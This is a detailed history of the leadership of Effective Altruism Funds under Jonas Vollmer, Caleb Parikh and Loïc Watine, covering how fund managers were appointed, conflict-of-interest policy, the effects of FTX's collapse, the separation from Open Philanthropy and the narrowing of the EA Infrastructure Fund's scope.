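# The leadership of Effective Altruism Funds: Jonas Vollmer, Caleb Parikh and Loïc Watine

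## What EA Funds is and what its head decides

Effective Altruism Funds (EA Funds) is a grantmaking organisation that pools money from many donors and has specialists choose where it goes. Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to look for ways to do the most good with their money or working lives. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's conferences and online forum and supports its local groups, created EA Funds in 2017. EA Funds runs four funds, three of which cover animal welfare, global health and development, and the effective altruism community. The fourth is the Transformative AI Fund, which in August 2026 replaced a fund for the long-term future that had mostly covered risks from advanced AI.

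Since 2020, EA Funds has had three heads: Jonas Vollmer, Caleb Parikh and, since January 2026, Loïc Watine. Committees of fund managers, not the head, choose most grants. The head has influence mainly by deciding who sits on those committees and under what conditions they work.

### How a donation becomes a grant

A donor first chooses how to split a gift among the funds. *EA Funds beta launch* (Vaughan, 2017) set out the original design, in which the donor makes one payment, gets one tax receipt and leaves the choice of charities to the fund managers. The design let donors choose the cause because people's values lead them to different ones. Fund managers were to choose the charities because it takes time and inside knowledge to find out which charity does the best work in a cause and which has a gap that no other funder will fill, and a few specialists can do this for everyone else.

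Donations legally belonged to CEA as soon as they arrived. Vaughan compared the arrangement to a donor-advised fund, an account whose donor gives up ownership of the money but keeps the right to advise on its use. In EA Funds that right passed to the fund manager, so every grant was formally a recommendation to CEA. Until 2022, "CEA" referred both to a legal charity with a board of trustees and to the community-building team inside it. The charity, which also housed separate projects such as the careers service 80,000 Hours, has since taken the name Effective Ventures.

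People and organisations apply for grants by filling in a form. By 2026 EA Funds was offering $1,000 to $500,000 and promising that the form would take less than an hour. Fund managers evaluate the applications and agree on a list of grants. At the end of 2019, CEA staff checked that each grant on the list was within the fund's scope, looked for serious risks of harm and confirmed that its purpose was legally charitable. The trustees then approved the grant, and staff collected bank details and paid it.

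CEA was then handling about 120 grants a year, at a cost of roughly $750 each in staff time. The fund managers volunteered their time, which was worth perhaps $2,000 to $4,000 per grant for a committee of four. No fee came out of donations. According to the EA Funds help page *Does any money go to the Centre for Effective Altruism*, CEA covered all the running costs, and EA Funds was to start raising its own money in 2021.

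### The four funds in 2020

The Centre for Effective Altruism (2020) reported that the four funds made $8.5 million in grants in 2019 and that the same platform moved another $3.4 million to individual charities.

The Animal Welfare Fund (AWF) concentrates on factory farming, with some room for subjects such as wild animal suffering. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) backed research on threats to humanity's survival and favoured work on making advanced AI safe. The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) pays for projects that multiply other people's efforts, such as events, research and fundraising for effective charities. It began as the EA Community Fund and became the EA Meta Fund in 2018. It took its present name in August 2020 after a trademark claim, as Vollmer (2020) announced in *The EA meta fund is now the EA infrastructure fund*.

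EAIF was in an awkward position because CEA and the projects it housed were natural applicants. Another EA Funds help page, *Will the EA Infrastructure Fund make grants*, listed the safeguards: CEA applied through the ordinary public procedure, and fund managers with close ties to an applicant had to stand aside.

The Global Health and Development Fund (GHDF) works differently from the other three. Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell, an organisation that researches which charities save or improve the most lives per dollar, managed it alone from the start. Hassenfeld's first allocation, reported in *Update on Effective Altruism Funds* in 2017, gave the entire fund to the Against Malaria Foundation, in line with GiveWell's advice to all donors at the time. The fund's grant schedule also followed GiveWell's.

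According to a comment under EA Funds' 2021 announcement of new fund managers, if GHDF ran short of money for a good opportunity, its managers would expect to find the money elsewhere, for instance from Open Philanthropy, the large foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. So more donations to GHDF may not change which projects get funded. A head of EA Funds can advertise GHDF and bring in donors, but GiveWell judges which grants it should make, and there is no committee for the head to rebuild.

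### Who decides what

The trustees had final approval over every grant but rarely had reason to refuse one. In 2017 CEA expected to refuse a recommendation only if it went against the fund's stated goals or fell outside CEA's charitable purposes. In practice, the fund managers chose the grants. Each fund's chair coordinated the committee and proposed new members but, as of late 2019, had no extra vote.

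CEA's *CEA is hiring for a Director of EA Funds*, the 2025 advertisement for the post that Watine later took, gives the clearest list of the head's powers. The director sets strategy, hires and manages the fund managers, designs their working process, cultivates donors and deals with other funders. The fund managers make the "granting decisions within the individual fund areas". The advertised job is inside CEA and reports to its chief executive, whereas Vollmer answered to the board from December 2020. The split between running the organisation and choosing the grants was much the same in both cases.

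The head's role has never been fully separate from grantmaking, and even a head without a vote can influence a grant. According to the 2025 advertisement, the director would also evaluate applications personally while the team was short-staffed. When Vollmer filled in as chair of the EA Infrastructure Fund in 2021, the fund described the head as voting only "consultatively". CEA's *Giving What We Can and EA Funds now operate independently of CEA* (2020) credited Vollmer's hands-on advice to fund managers with better results in a few cases, but omitted the details because they were personal.

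The head probably has the most influence through appointments, because committee members bring their own contacts and their own sense of what is promising. Before 2020, the fund chairs and CEA agreed on new members jointly, according to CEA's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019). In Vollmer's first winter as head, EA Funds held a formal appointment round in which sitting fund managers could re-apply for their places (EA Funds, 2021). Writing for the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2026, Watine ranked the head of EAIF among the most important hires of the year.

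Paying grantmakers is a related option, but it helps less than it might seem to. In late 2019 a donor suggested that EA Funds pay its volunteers so that they could give applicants more feedback. CEA replied that most of them lacked time more than money. Salaries help only if they free up hours that people would otherwise spend working elsewhere, which suggests hiring full-time grantmakers. CEA was already considering this but thought it was at least six months away. Full-time grantmakers also need a budget, and EA Funds could not set the size of that budget as long as CEA paid the running costs.

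### One manager for two funds, 2017 to 2018

CEA proposed the idea on 8 February 2017 in *Introducing the EA Funds*, while it was taking part in Y Combinator, an American programme that coaches and invests in start-ups. Because Y Combinator was especially good at helping organisations increase revenue, CEA spent those months on moving money. Within about a month of the launch, more than $572,000 had passed through the funds, according to *CEA strategic update, March 2017*.

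All the first fund managers worked for GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. Hassenfeld managed the global health fund, Lewis Bollard the animal welfare fund, and Nick Beckstead both the long-term future and community funds. Beckstead was also a trustee of CEA, which the community fund could support. CEA disclosed this conflict at the outset.

Some readers asked what the point was of giving to Open Philanthropy's staff by another route. Vaughan answered with a worst case, in which a fund manager finds nothing better than what Open Philanthropy already supports. The manager can then give the money to one of Open Philanthropy's existing grantees, and Open Philanthropy can cut its own grant by the same amount, so the donor has in effect added to Open Philanthropy's budget. The gift does at least as much good as the last dollar that Open Philanthropy spends, which Vaughan thought might well beat a gift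 to GiveWell's top charities. The argument is sound if the manager spends the money.

That assumption proved wrong for two of the funds. Henry Stanley, a donor, complained more than once on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2018 that the funds paid out rarely, kept their balances in cash and published no schedule. Stanley cited a survey in which organisations in the movement valued a donation a year away at 12% less than one today, which means a million dollars held for a year would be worth about $120,000 less to them.

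In July, Gaensbauer (2018) put the case more sharply in *The EA Community and Long Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*. Beckstead's two funds had made one grant each since launch. LTFF had given about $14,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and had more than $1 million unspent, while the community fund had given about $83,000 to EA Sweden and had almost $600,000 unspent. CEA staff had twice promised an update, once within "the next couple of weeks", but had published neither. Gaensbauer also pointed out that donors could read on the website to expect grants to newer organisations, but Beckstead had reported in April having no time to vet unsolicited proposals and expecting to make grants about once a year, mostly to familiar organisations. Beckstead was sending small projects to EA Grants, a separate CEA programme, which was not taking applications.

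Beckstead explained the delay in his reply to Gaensbauer. Open Philanthropy could pay for most of the grants he wanted to make and had far more money, so he put his work there first. The overlap that Vaughan had presented as a safety net gave Beckstead little reason to use the funds. Having a single manager does not explain the delay, because Hassenfeld and Bollard also worked alone and had paid out $1.5 million and $750,000 that spring. By the time he replied, Beckstead had recommended grants that would empty both his funds. The grants went to established organisations, including CEA, which some donors said they could have picked without help.

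In August, CEA's *EA Funds an update from CEA* (2018) conceded that CEA had moved staff from EA Funds to other projects early in the year and should have been more open about it. It also announced Beckstead's departure. Gaensbauer's post cannot have caused the departure, since Beckstead had raised the idea when drafting the April statement and CEA had begun looking for successors in late May. Stanley's earlier posts are harder to rule out as a cause, and CEA later acknowledged that feedback from donors had inspired much of the reform. One reader of the update was concerned that, by their count, about $1.66 million of the $7.37 million paid out so far, or 22%, had gone to bodies affiliated with CEA.

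### Committees without a director, 2018 to 2020

In autumn 2018 CEA replaced Beckstead with two committees of five (*Announcing new EA Funds management teams*). Luke Ding, an early donor to the movement, chaired the Meta Fund, and Matt Fallshaw, a technology entrepreneur, chaired LTFF. Jonas Vollmer, then at the EA Foundation, was one of LTFF's advisers. Bollard stayed as chair of AWF and gained three colleagues. CEA expected committees to spend more hours finding and vetting grants, explain their decisions in more detail and draw on a wider circle of contacts. It also wanted more people to gain experience as grantmakers. Hassenfeld continued to run GHDF alone, as "something of a control group".

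The three committees were to make grants every November, February and June. CEA thought they were most likely to fail because their members could not agree, so it let each committee choose how to make decisions and planned to compare the results after the June 2019 round. EA Funds' *November 2018: EA Meta Fund Grants* (2018) lists the Meta Fund's first grants, which totalled $129,000 and went to eight recipients, from $45,000 for 80,000 Hours to $5,000 for a community centre in Berkeley.

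Several members left within a year. In June 2019 Fallshaw stepped down and Matt Wage became chair of LTFF. Tara Mac Aulay left the Meta Fund for a start-up, and Peter McIntyre of 80,000 Hours joined on the condition that he take no part in grants to 80,000 Hours or CEA. Two members of AWF's committee left because their employer, Animal Charity Evaluators, had set up its own fund. Kieran Greig, Karolina Sarek and Alexandria Beck joined the committee. One reader of the announcement complained that new staff seemed to arrive more often than grants went out. Another pointed out that LTFF and the Meta Fund had each lost one member out of five. Donors had other complaints in 2019, including some about LTFF's grants to individuals.

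Very few staff supported the committees. Marek Duda was responsible for EA Funds at CEA in 2018. By December 2019, Sam Deere was Project Lead and handled strategy, technology and donor relations, while Chloe Malone of CEA's operations team handled due diligence and payments. Together they amounted to about 1.3 full-time staff. Parikh later used the same title, but Deere had less authority, reporting to a manager within CEA, which had the final say on who joined a committee.

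Deere's team already thought that EA Funds would do better as a separately managed organisation with its own director, and guessed this might happen between late 2020 and mid-2021. CEA took up the idea in its plan for 2020 because it wanted to concentrate on places where people meet and discuss effective altruism, and moving donations was a different kind of work. It also believed that EA Funds and Giving What We Can, its project for people who pledge a tenth of their income to charity, could achieve more with their own staff and attention. One commenter welcomed the plan, saying that CEA had a habit of announcing projects, which discouraged others from starting or funding similar ones, and then not carrying them out.

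CEA committed less firmly to EA Funds than to Giving What We Can, its pledge project. It planned to look first for someone to lead Giving What We Can, and only then to "consider focusing more" on finding an executive for EA Funds, spinning it out, or both. It ended up hiring leaders for both projects in July 2020.

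## Jonas Vollmer, 2020 to 2022: a formal process for choosing fund managers

Before joining EA Funds, Vollmer co-founded and ran the Center on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit that researches AI safety. It was called the Effective Altruism Foundation until March 2020, and Vollmer was already working there when he advised LTFF in 2018. He had trained in medicine and economics, according to his Effective Altruism Forum profile.

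CEA hired Vollmer in July 2020. In December he passed probation and began reporting to the charity's board instead of to Max Dalton, CEA's executive director. The same arrangement already applied to 80,000 Hours. EA Funds now set its own strategy, but CEA still provided operational support, and both remained part of one legal charity.

### The first year's figures and the donors' complaints

Donations to the four funds rose by 45% in 2020, to $6.5 million. Vollmer was in the post for less than half the year, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise was due to him. The number of new donors had already grown markedly by June, which CEA thought was probably due to promotion on its other websites and links from blogs. CEA still gave Vollmer a significant share of the credit. EA Funds granted $6.9 million in 2020, down from $8.5 million in 2019, although CEA published the 2020 figure before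 the year ended.

LTFF received 114 applications in one round, up from a previous record of 91. EA Funds had advertised more and approached promising people before they applied. But the number of high-quality applications rose more slowly, if at all, so the extra applications mostly added to the fund managers' reading.

Donors also seemed happier. In a survey, 504 of them rated their willingness to recommend EA Funds to someone who shared their interests at 8.5 out of 10 on average. At the start of the year the average had been 7.1 among 535 donors, but that survey had asked about recommending the funds to any friend or colleague. Some of the rise probably comes from the new wording, because a donor who cares about AI risk no longer has to imagine recommending the funds to someone who does not. Donors rated the grants at 8.2 for GHDF and AWF, 7.5 for LTFF and 7.3 for EAIF.

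CEA listed the main complaints that donors had made in 2019 and what EA Funds had done about each.

| Complaint | Response |
|---|---|
| Grants did not match donors' expectations, especially at LTFF | Described the funds' riskier and harder-to-explain grants on their web pages; removed the default split between funds, so that donors had to choose each one |
| LTFF did not support climate charities, as some donors had expected | Made clear on LTFF's page that climate change would not be a focus; added a separate climate fund to the platform |
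| Donors heard too little about results | Sent more frequent emails, including regular reports on grants |
| The funds handled conflicts of interest poorly | Clarified the policy and improved the checks on grants |
| Some grants were outside a fund's scope or of low quality | Clarified each fund's scope; drafted guidelines for avoiding harmful grants |

Most of these changes helped donors understand what they were funding, and did not change how the funds chose grants. CEA still defended some of the grants that donors had found strange, such as one for Rob Miles's YouTube channel. LTFF's next three reports drew less criticism. But a clearer web page did not help donors who thought the grants were bad. The head's main way to improve the grants was to change who chose them.

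### The appointments of 2021

Until then, EA Funds had appointed fund managers without fixed terms and in what it called a "somewhat ad hoc way". Vollmer replaced this with a competition that ran from December 2020 to February 2021. The most urgent reason was a shortage of time, since applications were at a record level and several fund managers expected to leave soon. EA Funds also wanted to review fund managers' performance regularly and to find people who were good at active grantmaking, which means seeking out or helping to create projects to fund.

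EA Funds asked sitting fund managers, trustees and advisers to nominate candidates, who could then nominate others. It did not advertise the posts. Sixty-six new people applied, and some sitting managers reapplied.

Candidates took a work test or submitted an existing piece of work, such as one from an application to Open Philanthropy. In the test, they evaluated a grant and wrote about their ideas for active grantmaking. Candidates for chair also wrote about their fund's strategy. In most cases, at least two reviewers graded the work without knowing who had written it. EA Funds then interviewed candidates and checked formal and informal references.

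Vollmer made the final decisions with three of the trustees: Claire Zabel, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Nick Beckstead, who had once managed two of the funds alone. They found it hard to weigh test results against references, because a strong candidate can have a bad day, but relying heavily on informal references can produce a committee of people who think alike. They took a middle course and admitted that they were not sure it was right. Some candidates judged grants very well but had below-average ideas for new projects, or the reverse, and the four gave slightly more weight to judgement.

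They appointed twelve fund managers for two-year terms, with the March and April 2021 round as a trial. Kieran Greig took over as chair of AWF, which had six members. Asya Bergal, a researcher at AI Impacts, became chair of LTFF, whose other members included Adam Gleave and Oliver Habryka. EAIF had an entirely new team of Max Daniel, Michelle Hutchinson and Buck Shlegeris, but no chair, so Vollmer took on the chair's duties. Fund managers had been volunteers until then, but Bergal explained in a comment under the announcement that they could now choose to be paid $40 an hour.

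Fund managers were still short of time after the competition. LTFF and EAIF now had three members each, down from five when they started in 2018. In March, LTFF received 129 applications and still had 96 to evaluate after quick rejections, according to *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* (2021). EA Funds planned to appoint more people within months.

In the meantime, EA Funds brought in guest fund managers, who joined a committee for one or more rounds. Daniel Eth, Ozzie Gooen and Evan Hubinger joined LTFF, and Ben Kuhn joined EAIF. Guests brought different viewpoints and gained experience, and EA Funds could see how they worked before offering them a permanent place. But the chair had to train them, and the permanent fund managers had to check their recommendations more closely.

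### Objections to the private process

EA Funds argued that fund managers control large sums and see sensitive information, and that it is hard to judge whether a stranger can be trusted with either. It also believed that fund managers with many contacts do better, and that a public competition would take applicants and staff more time. It had some evidence for staying within its network, since candidates recommended directly to EA Funds did better on the anonymised tests, on average, than those recommended by other candidates or community members. This evidence is limited because everyone in the comparison had come through somebody's network, so it gives no direct information about people outside. The average is also an imperfect guide because EA Funds needed only the best few candidates, who can come from a group with a low average.

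Brian Tan, a commenter, accepted the private process for permanent posts but asked for a public form for would-be guests. Vollmer objected that if 200 people each spent an hour on the form, filling about five places would take 200 hours, while those five guests would work only about 250 hours in total. Tan replied that a first form could take just ten minutes, which would reduce the total to about 33 hours, and that EA Funds could then contact the best 10 to 30 people. Vollmer agreed that this could be a good idea once EA Funds had a faster way to screen applications.

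Tan had the better argument, I think one can fairly say, because a guest's place was worth more than the hours worked in it.

It could lead to a permanent post, as it had for Hubinger by June. Michael Aird, another commenter, thought, though not confidently, that organisations in the movement relied slightly too much on private hiring. Aird became a guest fund manager at EAIF three months later.

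Another commenter worried that everyone at EAIF seemed to be a longtermist, someone who gives great moral weight to the distant future. This mattered because EAIF pays for much of the movement's community building, including for people who care more about present-day poverty or animals. EA Funds replied that it had received far more strong applications from longtermists. It wanted a better balance and had approached more candidates, but would still appoint people mostly on their performance in the process. Kuhn, who worked on present-day issues, was only a guest. EAIF later improved the balance by permanently appointing Peter Wildeford, chosen partly for his expertise in global health and animal welfare, according to *September-December 2021*.

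LTFF had a similar imbalance. EA Funds acknowledged that LTFF's members mainly knew about AI and broad strategy for the long-term future, and planned to ask outside experts about other risks. It preferred generalists to specialists in, say, biological risks because it received few applications in any one of those areas. Aird had been uneasy that LTFF presented itself as open to all long-term causes while mostly funding work on AI, and suggested that at least one member spend half their time on other risks. Vollmer agreed with Aird's points. The small number of applications is not a strong reason to leave specialists out, since people working on other risks may be less likely to apply to a committee that mostly knows about AI.

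### Conflicts of interest

Bergal had recently accepted a job at Open Philanthropy when EA Funds announced the appointments. EA Funds disclosed this and wrote that it expected the benefits to outweigh the downsides, without explaining either. Appointing Bergal fitted poorly with one of EA Funds' own aims for the competition, which was to give spending power to people who did not already have it, for example through a job at a large foundation. The overlap became more serious as the funds came to rely on Open Philanthropy's money, and both Bergal and Daniel later resigned as chairs because of their ties to it.

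In March 2021 Vollmer hoped to publish the conflict-of-interest policy within weeks. When a reader asked about it again in January 2022, he replied that EA Funds was "thinly staffed" and posted an internal draft.

The draft covered any relationship with an applicant that could seriously bias a fund manager, such as a romance, close friendship, close working relationship or shared home. The fund manager had to disclose the relationship to the chair, or to the executive director if the fund manager was the chair, but did not have to say what kind it was. By default, they then took no part in the discussion or the vote and gave up access to the evaluation document. Colleagues could still ask them for information, as they might any outside referee.

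The draft made an exception when nobody else could judge the application well. EA Funds would first try to pass it to another good grantmaker. If that was difficult, and the alternative was no evaluation or a much worse one, someone with a conflict could evaluate it, provided that the chair and the executive director discussed the case carefully. The draft gave the example of an AI safety researcher who shares a house with the only fund manager who understands the research. The exception is sensible for a small field, but it weakens the protection where fund managers and applicants know each other best. The draft had no rule for a chair, such as Bergal, whose employer might finance the whole fund.

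### Small grants and year-round applications

In December 2020 EA Funds was considering three long-term models. It could expand its small grants, probably with more active grantmaking. It could offer financial services, such as cheap donor-advised funds with a choice of investments. Or it could try to persuade more people to give effectively, by making it easy to donate and publishing engaging material. If none of these looked promising, it would probably carry on without trying to grow.

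EA Funds sought out small grants and had already cut its minimum grant from $10,000 to $1,000. In June 2021, Vollmer announced in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime* that LTFF and EAIF would accept applications all year. The old timetable, which he had set out that February in *Apply to EA Funds now*, had three deadlines a year, with decisions 26 days after each. Someone who missed the March deadline by a day would normally have waited until 9 July for an answer, although the two funds could handle urgent cases sooner.

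In a question session that the EA Infrastructure Fund held the same month, Vollmer, who was still its interim chair, said he believed that the movement had billions of dollars available and too few good projects to spend them on. He thought a decision about $100,000 therefore deserved only about as much attention as a decision about two and a half weeks of a senior employee's time. Grantmakers, in his view, should put the time they saved into helping projects succeed. Hutchinson was more cautious, because she wanted most donors to be able to see some sense in every grant. Vollmer preferred to judge a project on its merits first and, if it was too unusual for the fund's donors, to send it to a private funder. In July EA Funds appointed Daniel as permanent chair.

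EAIF grew quickly under the new system. Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021), in *EA Infrastructure Fund November 2021 grant recommendations*, expected its grants for the year to exceed $5 million, more than 2.7 times the 2020 total. Between May and August it approved 71% of the applications it fully considered. The fund managers thought this seemed high and asked Vollmer to check a sample. He found very few grants that seemed too weak.

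Donations to EAIF did not keep up, falling from $1.7 million in January to November 2020 to $1.4 million in the same months of 2021. Daniel and colleagues expected a gap of more than $3 million a year that perhaps only large funders could fill. Open Philanthropy had already given $500,000. Vollmer may have been right that the movement as a whole had plenty of money, but a few large funders held much of it, and EAIF now needed their support.

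Fund managers were also still short of time. Daniel and colleagues thought extra hours would be best spent on active grantmaking, but they had so little time that they shortened their public reports. Linch Zhang, who became a guest at LTFF in January 2022, wrote in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022) that all of its grantmakers were part-time and extremely busy. Donors found it harder to follow the funds' work. In December 2021, one donor inferred from the published balances that LTFF had made no grants since April, and Vollmer explained in the comments on *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime* that the funds had made dozens of grants since their last reports.

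### The handover to Caleb Parikh

Vollmer probably left in the first months of 2022. He was still answering questions on behalf of EA Funds on 13 January, and on 3 April *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2022) named him as one of three people starting the fellowship, a scholarship programme that closed in 2023. No published source appears to give the exact date, his reasons for leaving or how EA Funds chose Parikh. Vollmer later became chief operating officer of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the development of AI.

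Parikh had worked for CEA as a contractor on improving how people in the movement reason, and had been a research assistant at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. The earliest firm evidence that Parikh was head of EA Funds is a comment posted under the username calebp after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founders had financed a large fund for projects in the movement, and Parikh reassured applicants that EA Funds was still paying its grants, though more slowly than usual.

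## Caleb Parikh, 2022 to 2025: separation from Open Philanthropy and a shortage of money

Besides his research work, Parikh had done community building and worked on global health policy, according to his Effective Altruism Forum profile. He took over an organisation whose grantmaking had grown much faster than its staff. In 2022 the four funds paid out more than $35 million, about five times as much as in 2020. EAIF granted $13 million, LTFF $12 million, AWF $6.4 million and GHDF $4.8 million. In August 2023 Parikh was still EA Funds' only full-time employee. Running costs were about $700,000 a year, or 2% of the money moved, and included fees to Effective Ventures for services such as paying the grants.

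LTFF was clearly under strain. In 2020 it received 211 applications and funded 34 of them, for about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 and funded 263, for about $9.1 million. Bergal (2023) wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that its managers generally worked three to ten hours a week around other jobs. The switch to year-round applications had made this harder, because each manager had to track many separate deadlines instead of having one busy stretch per round. Bergal still thought the switch had been worthwhile because it brought in good projects that other funders missed. But Bergal also wrote that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine", as managers now rarely discussed grants with each other.

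### The collapse of FTX

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. EA Funds had moved its donation platform to Giving What We Can that year, and both projects belonged to Effective Ventures, which had received money from FTX. Giving What We Can's *Update on GWWC donation platform* assured donors that the legal entities involved would be solvent even without the FTX money and would continue to accept and grant donations. While payments were delayed, Parikh asked applicants who needed a decision within two weeks to email him directly, and pointed people to Open Philanthropy's programme for those who had lost FTX funding.

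The collapse did more lasting damage by increasing applications relative to the money available. People who might have gone to FTX's fund now applied to LTFF, and each decision mattered more because rejected projects had fewer other possible funders. Donations to LTFF and EAIF fell over the same period. Parikh attributed this partly to falling cryptocurrency and technology share prices, and acknowledged that he had spent little time on donors. LTFF raised its bar for grants twice, first because the field as a whole had less money and then because its own cash was running low.

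### Why EA Funds and Open Philanthropy separated

After FTX collapsed, EA Funds depended even more visibly on Open Philanthropy, which paid its whole operations budget. In 2022 Open Philanthropy also provided 40% of LTFF's funding and 84% of EAIF's. The two funds' chairs, Bergal and Max Daniel, worked at Open Philanthropy and reported to Claire Zabel. Zabel also sat on the board of Effective Ventures and met Parikh regularly to advise him on EA Funds' strategy and daily work.

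In August 2023 EA Funds announced that it would separate from Open Philanthropy, whose staff had proposed the first steps earlier that year. Daniel stepped down immediately, and Bergal planned to do so in October. Parikh would meet a different board member, and Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grants with a temporary offer to match donations.

Parikh wanted small projects to have more than one possible funder, people to feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and EA Funds to be able to back work that Open Philanthropy found less promising. Open Philanthropy had attached few conditions to its grants, and most of its staff knew little about what the funds were doing. Even so, several fund managers had told Parikh that they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight in their decisions. Neither he nor the Open Philanthropy grantmaker responsible for EA Funds thought this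 was necessary. This is the best evidence that EA Funds' dependence on Open Philanthropy affected its grants, because the managers were deferring to a funder that had not asked them to.

The separation was only partial. EA Funds was "unlikely" to let a chair work at Open Philanthropy again, but ordinary fund managers still could. Parikh wanted to seek out and help create projects in information security, and planned for Open Philanthropy to fund this work at first. EA Funds remained legally part of Effective Ventures. Rebecca Kagan, a board member and former LTFF fund manager, said Effective Ventures' boards still supervised project leads directly in most respects.

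One reader asked how EA Funds would bring more varied perspectives into grantmaking, the first benefit on Parikh's list. Parikh initially answered that he had no explicit plans to do so. He would choose managers mainly for their judgement, and they would fund whatever they thought most cost-effective. The reader thought this made the list a little misleading, and Parikh accepted the point. A second funder can still make different decisions without planning to, but less often if it hires from the same circles as the first.

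Parikh expected the change to cause problems. EA Funds had spent roughly a hundred times as long evaluating grants as raising money, and would now have to spend far more time on fundraising. It would probably have to reject projects it thought were good, and the chairs would be hard to replace.

### The matching offer

For six months, Open Philanthropy would give $2 for every $1 that the public donated to LTFF or EAIF, up to $3.5 million per fund. Zabel said Open Philanthropy wanted to amplify the judgement of donors who had assessed the funds for themselves. Very large donors did not qualify, because EA Funds might come to depend on them instead.

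Matching also eased the old worry that a gift to EA Funds might only free up Open Philanthropy's money for other projects, since an extra dollar now brought matching money to the fund. But Zabel expected that the matching money would otherwise have gone to other longtermist grants, so the extra dollar did not add $2 to the field.

LTFF's managers were confident that they could spend $1 million a month on projects above their bar. Parikh expected $120,000 a month in donations, to which Open Philanthropy would add $240,000. That left $640,000 a month unfunded, or $3.84 million over six months. Since Open Philanthropy would add two dollars to each new dollar donated, Parikh asked the public for a third of the gap, which was another $213,000 a month, or about $1.27 million in all.

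This target was too low because it left out the cap on Open Philanthropy's match. Together with the $720,000 that Parikh already expected, it would have brought donations to about $2 million. A full match would have cost Open Philanthropy $4 million, but it had offered only $3.5 million, so LTFF would have ended up with about $5.5 million instead of $6 million. To reach $6 million, LTFF needed $2.5 million from donors, which was $1.78 million more than Parikh expected. The target for EAIF was sound. EAIF could spend $800,000 a month and needed about $1.6 million in total donations, which would have drawn $3.2 million from Open Philanthropy.

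In a second appeal on 29 August, which took the cap into account, EA Funds now asked for $2.7 million in total donations to LTFF and $1.7 million to EAIF, including $200,000 from each fund's donors towards operating costs. By 13 September LTFF had raised about $1.1 million and EAIF about $500,000. Linch Zhang, who was running the appeal, thought neither fund was still badly short of money for the next six months, although both could make good use of more. The targets were evidently closer to what the funds would ideally spend than to what they needed to keep going.

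Donors had filled LTFF's match by 21 December 2023, which means they had given at least $1.75 million. EAIF had drawn only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million by then, implying about $650,000 in donations, and Zhang did not expect it to draw the rest before the offer ended in January. By 2 January it had drawn about $1.5 million. EAIF had relied on Open Philanthropy for most of its money, so it had fewer donors of its own when the fixed grants stopped.

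### Replacing the chairs

Parikh gave four reasons why good fund managers were hard to hire. Few people had had the chance to practise grantmaking, and EA Funds had too few experienced grantmakers to manage newcomers. Strong candidates had other valuable things to do. Some also feared that a close association with effective altruism would limit their careers, and the FTX scandal probably added to that fear.

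Bergal's explanation was partly that she doubted whether people doing good research should also take on grantmaking, so she had not been very good at persuading them. Kagan thought that EA Funds had recruited from too narrow a pool and should hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise. Kagan had left LTFF because FTX's collapse created work for the Effective Ventures board. Kagan did not return, partly out of scepticism about moving money mostly within existing social circles with little supervision. That criticism applied to the private appointments of 2021 as much as to anything Parikh had done. Parikh's four reasons are consistent with it, since a wider search for full-time staff would have eased at least the first and third.

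In October 2023 EA Funds advertised publicly for a full-time chair of LTFF, at $120,000 to $240,000 a year. The chair would start with a three-month trial and ideally live in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Parikh worked. EA Funds acknowledged in the advertisement that the fund had "significant strategic confusion". Its managers disagreed about how far to concentrate on AI, how willing the fund should be to oppose the large AI companies, and how much independent research was worth compared with established organisations. The chair would have to settle these questions as well as raise money, evaluate grants and manage people who had other jobs.

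Nobody seems to have taken the job. About two years later, a reader inferred from the website that EA Funds had not hired a chair, and asked whether LTFF had granted only $750,000 in 2025. The job advertisement had given an expected range of $5 million to $15 million a year. The $750,000 figure may be incomplete, because LTFF had stopped requiring all its grants to be made public.

Parikh filled both roles himself, although as head of EA Funds he was supposed to appoint and supervise the people who held them. He was acting chair of EAIF by late 2023. Undated notes on grantmakers by Austin and others, hosted by the forecasting company Manifold Markets, list him as chair of LTFF after Open Philanthropy's support ended in 2024.

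Zhang, who now worked for EA Funds nearly full-time, took over much of the public communication. Bergal had stopped requiring detailed reports on grants because managers were overwhelmed with applications, and had hoped they would write some voluntarily, but they mostly did not. Between August 2023 and December 2024, Zhang posted reports on past grants, appeals for money, question sessions and an explanation of what LTFF would fund at different budgets. These posts let donors see again how fund managers reasoned, at a time when EA Funds needed donations. But Effective Ventures' lawyers had to review Zhang's more important posts, and writing them did not shorten the queue of applications.

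### A narrower purpose for EAIF

The other part of the appeal to donors was to make EAIF easier to understand. It had made 499 grants worth $18.9 million since the start of 2020, to projects as different as local effective altruism groups, AI safety retreats and fundraising for global health charities. Parikh and Zhang (2023) proposed that it instead support "principles-first" effective altruism, meaning efforts to find out how to do the most good without deciding in advance which cause matters most.

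Parikh's main reason was that he could not tell whether EAIF was doing well. Its managers had to compare, for example, one person's future career in global health with another's in reducing long-term risks, and the fund had no agreed way to do so. Small donors had even less time than Open Philanthropy to work out what they were paying for. Parikh also thought the movement had become too focused on recruiting people into particular jobs. He wanted it to attract thoughtful people who might notice important problems others had missed.

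Under the plan, EAIF would pay for research comparing causes, for university groups that discussed several causes, and for tools that help people reason, such as forecasting platforms. It would no longer support an AI safety group, a student society for global health or travel to a conference on meat substitutes. Some cases were hard to classify. For example, a professional group in an American technology hub might be formally in scope but spend most of its time on AI, in which case LTFF should pay for it.

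One commenter pointed out that projects about AI or animals could apply to LTFF or AWF, but projects that built support for global health had nowhere to apply, because GHDF did not take applications. Zhang agreed that this was the most important short-term problem. He thought GHDF's donors might feel betrayed if their money went to such indirect work, and doubted that EA Funds could find people to evaluate it. Parikh was less worried about betrayal, provided that the fund described its purpose honestly and consulted donors, but he questioned whether these projects did more good than donations to GiveWell's recommended charities. The commenter replied that a small budget for student volunteers could raise much larger sums from outside the movement. That might be true of some groups, but EAIF would not find out which ones because it refused the whole category.

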